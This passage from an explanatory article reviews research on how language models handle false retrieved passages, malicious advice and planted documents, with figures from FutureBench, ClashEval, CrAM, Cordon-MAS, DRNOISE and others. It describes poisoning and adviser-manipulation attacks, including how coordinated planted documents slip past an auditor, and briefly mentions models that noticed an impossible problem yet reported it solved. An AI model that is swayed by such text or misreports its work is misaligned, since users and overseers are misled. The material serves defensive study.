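A further comparison, on 902 of the newer questions, tested the effect of checking the passage separately from the effect of giving it priority. All five models adopted more false answers when told to put the passage first, without checking it, than they did with the ordinary prompt. All five adopted fewer with the verifying prompt than with this passage-first prompt. For o4-mini, the rates were 82.3 percent with the ordinary prompt, 97.3 percent with the passage-first prompt and 95.6 percent with the verifying prompt. The harm therefore seems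 to come from deciding in advance to favor the passage, although the prompts also differ in other wording.

Another prompt told the models to weigh the passage against their own knowledge, and o4-mini's adoption of false answers fell to 69.0 percent. Nobody tested this prompt with true passages, so it may only have made the model less likely to accept any passage. The verifying prompt had that effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in questions about newer events. The model's adoption of false answers fell from 71.6 to 60.9 percent, but its accuracy on true passages also fell, from 71.6 to 56.0 percent. Of the 247 false answers it stopped giving, it replaced 243 with abstentions and only four with correct answers.

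### Putting the model's knowledge first

The warning worked much better on older events, where it helped the models tell true passages from false ones and did not just make them less likely to accept any passage. When told to verify, each model had replaced some of the correct answers it gave with the ordinary prompt with the false one. The warning restored 82.5 to 98.9 percent of those correct answers, depending on the model, including 546 of 552 for GPT-5.1. With true passages, all five models stayed within one percentage point of their accuracy with the ordinary prompt. The warned models were still using the passages, since GPT-5.1 could answer only 78 percent of the questions without one but about 92 percent with a true one.

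It may fail on new events, because a model can't fall back on knowledge it doesn't have. Without a passage, the six models answered between 1.3 and 10.0 percent of the newer questions correctly. *FutureBench* includes the warning on new events only for o4-mini, whose adoption of false answers fell from 82.3 to 75.2 percent while its accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points. Let f be the share of passages that are false. If adopting a false answer and missing a true one are equally bad, the warning is worth using when

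7.1 × f > 2.5 × (1 − f)

which means when more than about 26 percent of the passages are false. If adopting a false answer is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 3 percent.

Outdated knowledge could do more damage than missing knowledge. According to the warning, if a passage contradicts the model's knowledge, "the context is likely wrong". A model that learned that Brian Thompson runs UnitedHealthcare would therefore be instructed to reject the report of his shooting. *FutureBench* does not separate questions where a model had an outdated belief from those where it had none, so its results can't show how often this would happen.

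Nearly all the false passages were also fluent accounts of something that could have happened. The warning should work well on the water text, but the study has no results for physically impossible claims.

Telling o4-mini to work out its own answer first and keep it if the passage disagreed did not help. The model adopted 84.1 percent of the false answers on new events, slightly more than with the ordinary prompt. Asking for an explanation did not reliably reveal the conflict either. The researchers selected 31 cases where o4-mini had known the right answer but switched to the false one when told to verify, and asked it to state what it knew and whether the passage agreed. In 27 of them, it still gave the false answer and did not mention its earlier correct answer.

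### Comparing confidence with and without the text

A program outside the model can choose between the answer the model gives with a retrieved page and the one it gives without it, so the model doesn't have to follow an instruction about which to trust. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues did this by ranking each answer's average token probability among answers of the same kind and keeping the answer with the higher rank. Comparing the raw probabilities instead favours answers given with a page, because their probabilities were bunched near the top of the scale, while those of answers given without one were spread almost evenly.

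Some invented numbers show what the correction does. Suppose that one user asks a model when water freezes and another asks whether Brian Thompson is still chief executive:

| | Without the text | With the text | More probable answer | Higher-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water text | 0 degrees (probability 0.96, above 95% of such answers) | 100 degrees (0.98, above 50%) | 100 degrees: credulous | 0 degrees: correct |
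| Shooting report | Yes (0.93, above 90%) | No (0.98, above 50%) | No: correct | Yes: dogmatic |

Ranking corrects the first answer but makes the second one wrong. The model is confident in both of its old answers, so its confidence can't be used to tell which one is out of date.

ClashEval's results for the three models whose token probabilities were available show how both errors changed. The rates here are twice the published ones, so that each is a share of the cases where that error was possible:

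| Model | False texts adopted: no correction | Plain comparison | Ranked comparison | True texts rejected: no correction | Plain comparison | Ranked comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 39% | 21% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 51% | 22% | 6% | 11% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 47% | 22% | 4% | 9% | 38% |

For GPT-4o, the fall in credulity was worth the rise in dogmatism. The ranked comparison gave an accuracy of 75.4 percent, whereas replacing its answers at random until it rejected as many true texts would have given 57.5 percent, so the probabilities do contain useful information. For Llama 3, credulity fell slightly less than dogmatism rose. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.0 to 64.9 percent, but only because it gave fewer answers that matched neither the text nor its own earlier answer.

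In 2025 Yukun Huang, Sanxing Chen, Hongyi Cai and Bhuwan Dhingra called the aim of these methods "situated faithfulness", meaning that a model adjusts its trust in a supplied text according to its confidence in the text and in its own knowledge. They tested models with both correct and incorrect texts, including wrong claims posted on Reddit, and compared two methods. In one, a fixed rule uses the model's confidence scores to choose an answer, much as in ClashEval. In the other, the model answers from memory, reads the text, and then reasons about whether its answer or the text is more reliable.

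GPT-4o did better when it reasoned, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B did better with the fixed rule. Training Llama to prefer lines of reasoning that ended in the right answer improved its reasoning. This training rewards the model for being right whichever source it follows, so it could in principle reduce both errors. This still depends on the model having some sign that its knowledge is out of date.

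### Giving less weight to doubtful documents

A developer can also rate documents and make the model pay less attention to those with low ratings. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, did this by changing the model's attention heads. Each head divides its attention among the tokens before it in shares that add up to one. The method first rescales the documents' credibility scores to run from 0 to 1:

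rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

It then multiplies the attention on each document by the document's rescaled score, and scales all the shares up proportionally so that they sum to one again. Suppose a head gives 30 percent of its attention to each of three documents and 10 percent to the question, and the documents score 10, 7 and 1. Their rescaled scores are 1, 0.67 and 0. After the adjustment, the documents get 50, 33 and 0 percent of the head's attention, and the question gets 17 percent.

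Changing every head might damage other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore measured how much each head contributed to wrong answers. On 100 practice questions, they hid a false document from one head at a time and recorded how far the probability of the false answer fell. They modified only the heads with the largest effects. These are the shares of general knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA that three models answered exactly right:

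| Model | Four good documents | One false document added | Scores stated in the prompt | Attention changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 64.4% |

One false document among five roughly halved the models' accuracy, and changing their attention restored almost all of the lost accuracy. Telling the models the scores worked much less well, and made Llama 2 less accurate. This fits the finding of *The SMeL Test* that a model can recognise a bad source and still use it.

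The scores in this test were perfect, however. The researchers gave every good document a 10 and every false one a 1, which became 1 and 0 after rescaling, so the chosen heads gave no weight to the false documents. The test shows that a model can benefit from correct ratings, but it doesn't cover the harder task of producing them. Deng and colleagues report that the method also beat the alternatives when GPT-3.5 rated the documents.

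The rescaling could also cause dogmatism. The lowest-rated document always gets a score of zero, even if the ratings are 10, 10 and 9. If the first true report of an event comes from a small local newspaper with the lowest rating, the heads would give it no attention. With a single retrieved text, the highest and lowest ratings are the same, so the formula divides by zero.

*ReliabilityRAG* uses ratings differently. It looks for a large set of documents that don't contradict one another, giving priority to the more reliable ones, and has a mathematical guarantee that holds if an attacker has corrupted only a limited number of the documents. Its accuracy stays high on clean documents, which a remedy of this kind needs to show. But agreement between documents can't protect a model when a search returns only one page, as nearly happened with the rocks.

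### Training models to follow the text

Many developers want models that stay closer to the documents they receive. Si and colleagues trained models to do this with 10,000 synthetic questions. They took facts from the database Wikidata, such as the country where Super Mario originated, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each. For some questions, they replaced the true answer with a similar false one before GPT-4o wrote the text, so that a model relying on memory would answer incorrectly.

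For each question, the model produced several attempts, each containing reasoning, a full answer and a short answer. An attempt earned one point if its short answer matched the passage, another if the model could find the same short answer by reading the full answer in place of the passage, and a third for the right format. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts in each group more likely. Without the second point, the models learned to copy fragments of the passage instead of writing complete sentences.

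After training, Llama 3 8B gave the passage's false answer to 74.6 percent of FaithEval's science questions, up from 52.0 percent. It still answered them about as well as before when it had no passage, so training had made the model use its knowledge less readily without removing it.

Two other sets of questions, one with altered facts and one with the true ones, show the effect on both errors:

| Llama 3 8B | Gave the answer in a true passage | Gave the answer in a false passage | Difference |
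|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 58.2% | 1.1 points |
| After training | 84.9% | 80.9% | 4.0 points |

The model became much more likely to follow retrieved passages but hardly better at telling true ones from false ones. Si and colleagues intended this, and it suits a company that answers questions from its own reliable files. It would make a model that retrieves text from the open web more likely to repeat the water text.

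### Judging advice without hearing the adviser

The remedy in *Under the Influence* (first posted in February 2026 and revised in October) is to separate a suggestion from the words that make it persuasive. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave six models three tasks: finding a safe download among websites that spread viruses, choosing the best offer among online listings that included a scam, and picking the code change that really fixed a security flaw. Another model, which knew the solution, sent them either helpful or malicious advice.

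Without advice, the models solved about 71 percent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 points and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Yet when asked to rate the suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. They could tell the two apart but did not use that judgement when solving the tasks, like the models that pointed out an impossible problem and then reported it as solved.

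The researchers' "vigilance harness" is a program that makes three separate requests. One extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action without seeing the advice, and this rating is v. A third asks the model what it would do on its own. The program keeps an estimate of how useful the adviser is, written λ, which runs from 0 to 1. It first turns the rating into the likelihood that the adviser is benevolent:

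L = (1 + v) / 2

It then applies Bayes' rule to the current estimate:

B = L × λ / (L × λ + (1 − L) × (1 − λ))

It moves the estimate part of the way towards the result, with larger steps for stronger ratings:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (B − λ)

Finally, it compares the new λ with τ, the model's usual success rate at the task. If the two recommended actions differ, the program follows the adviser when λ is larger and the model when τ is larger.

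Suppose that λ starts at a neutral 0.5 and the model succeeds 70 percent of the time. A suggestion rated −0.6 gives L = 0.2 and B = 0.2, so λ falls to 0.41 and the program ignores the suggestion, which is sensible if the advice is malicious. But a suggestion rated +0.6 raises λ only to 0.59, so the program ignores that too. On the first decision, it would follow a suggestion only if the rating was above about 0.89. The shopping and code tasks have only one decision, so trust has no time to build up.

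This fits the results. Adding the published average changes together gives approximate success rates, here alongside a simpler remedy, a sentence warning the model that the advice may be manipulative:

| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| No adviser at all | 71% | 71% |

The harness lost 17.2 of the 19.9 points gained from helpful advice, although Robinson and colleagues write in the abstract that it retains this benefit. With the harness, the models did about as well as they would have without an adviser. The harness raises the average success rate above that with no remedy only if more than about a third of the advice is malicious. Robinson and colleagues attribute the loss to the models' high success rates, which leave them little to gain from listening. A reader with much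 less knowledge would have a lower τ and would listen more.

The tests covered advice about actions, not factual claims, but the same design could work on a retrieved text. The model would extract the claim in one request, rate its plausibility in a second without seeing the page's footnotes and experts, and answer from memory in a third. This should keep the model from accepting the water text. But if its training data were old, the model would also rate the shooting report as implausible, and several such ratings would lower its trust in an accurate news site.

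### Keeping the document from the model that answers

A stricter design never lets the answering model read the documents. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four components. An extractor reads the pages and reduces each to short claims, leaving out the rhetoric. An auditor compares the claims, a gate checks whether the remaining claims can answer the question, and a synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone.

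The auditor calculates a risk for each claim:

risk = influence × (1 − support)

Influence is how much the answer would change without the claim. Support is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if its risk is above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.8 fails if none of the other claims agree with it, but passes with a risk of 0.4 if half of them do.

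An ordinary system endorsed the false claim in 27.5 percent of cases when given documents that an attacker had designed to mislead, compared with 2.1 percent for this system. On two of the five question sets, just telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information lowered endorsement from 34 to 24 percent, while the full design lowered it to zero.

On clean documents, however, the design refused to answer 40 percent of the questions. On average it answered about 49 percent correctly and 11 percent wrongly. The ordinary system answered everything, about 53 percent correctly and 47 percent wrongly. The stricter design is therefore better unless refusing to answer is nearly as bad as being wrong. Yu and colleagues argue that users can at least learn from a refusal that the evidence is weak, which they can't learn from the ordinary system's wrong answers.

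The auditor compares claims with other documents, not with the model's own knowledge of the world. It could reject the first true report of a murder because no other page confirmed it, and accept the water text if several websites had copied it. When attackers planted documents that supported one another, 70.3 percent got past the audit.

*PIPES* (2026) describes a program that screens what a search or other tool returns before the model reads it. The program uses both where the text came from and what a page of that kind should contain. A news article about a storm, for example, should not contain a request for a Social Security number. The program does not flag a passage merely because its source is untrusted, which should prevent some dogmatism. But it might miss a false freezing point on a page about water, because a freezing point is normal content for such a page.

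### Letting the model look further

A model that can run more searches doesn't have to choose between one text and its memory. In practice it may stop too early. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave research agents, which are models that plan and run their own searches, 100 tasks about invented organisations. One task asks which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. The agent can work out the answer, Brindle Components, by combining certificates with delivery records. In a second version, the researchers added a single trade review that wrongly names another company:

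| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

All the records supporting the right answer were still available, but the agents made fewer searches and read fewer of them once they had found a direct answer. They sometimes gave the false answer even after retrieving the evidence against it.

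Instructing the agents to verify helped somewhat here. In one comparison, the instruction raised correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100. Among tasks the agents solved when the false document was absent, it lowered the share answered with the false value from 84.0 to 69.1 percent. The agents could check the claim against other records, whereas the models in *FutureBench* could only inspect the passage.

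A simple calculation shows why a small tendency to stop early does so much damage. If disproving a claim takes m steps, and the agent has a probability s of stopping before each one and accepting the claim, it will accept the claim with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent with a 20 percent chance of stopping before each of five steps has a 67 percent chance of stopping before it completes them all. Allowing more searches doesn't help an agent that has already stopped. A developer could instead require the agent to find the underlying records before it answers.

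The main comparison in *DRNOISE* includes no accurate summaries, so an agent that ignored every summary would do perfectly. The comparison would need accurate summaries to show whether a more persistent agent also wastes searches on them or wrongly rejects them.

### Developers' published rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec both direct a model to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email containing a request to forward a password, the model should take note of the request but need not obey it. These general rules cover which instructions a model follows, not which statements it accepts as true. A model could ignore every instruction on a web page and still repeat the page's false claim that water freezes at 100 degrees.

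The constitution's guidance on even-handedness is more relevant to the question. It says Claude should state clear empirical facts plainly, and gives the roundness of the Earth as an example. That would be enough to decide how Claude should treat the water text when a user asks about real water. But the guidance doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before Claude overrules a page, or how Claude should allow for evidence that has changed since its training. Gemini 3, for example, treated its mistaken belief about the year as a clear fact.
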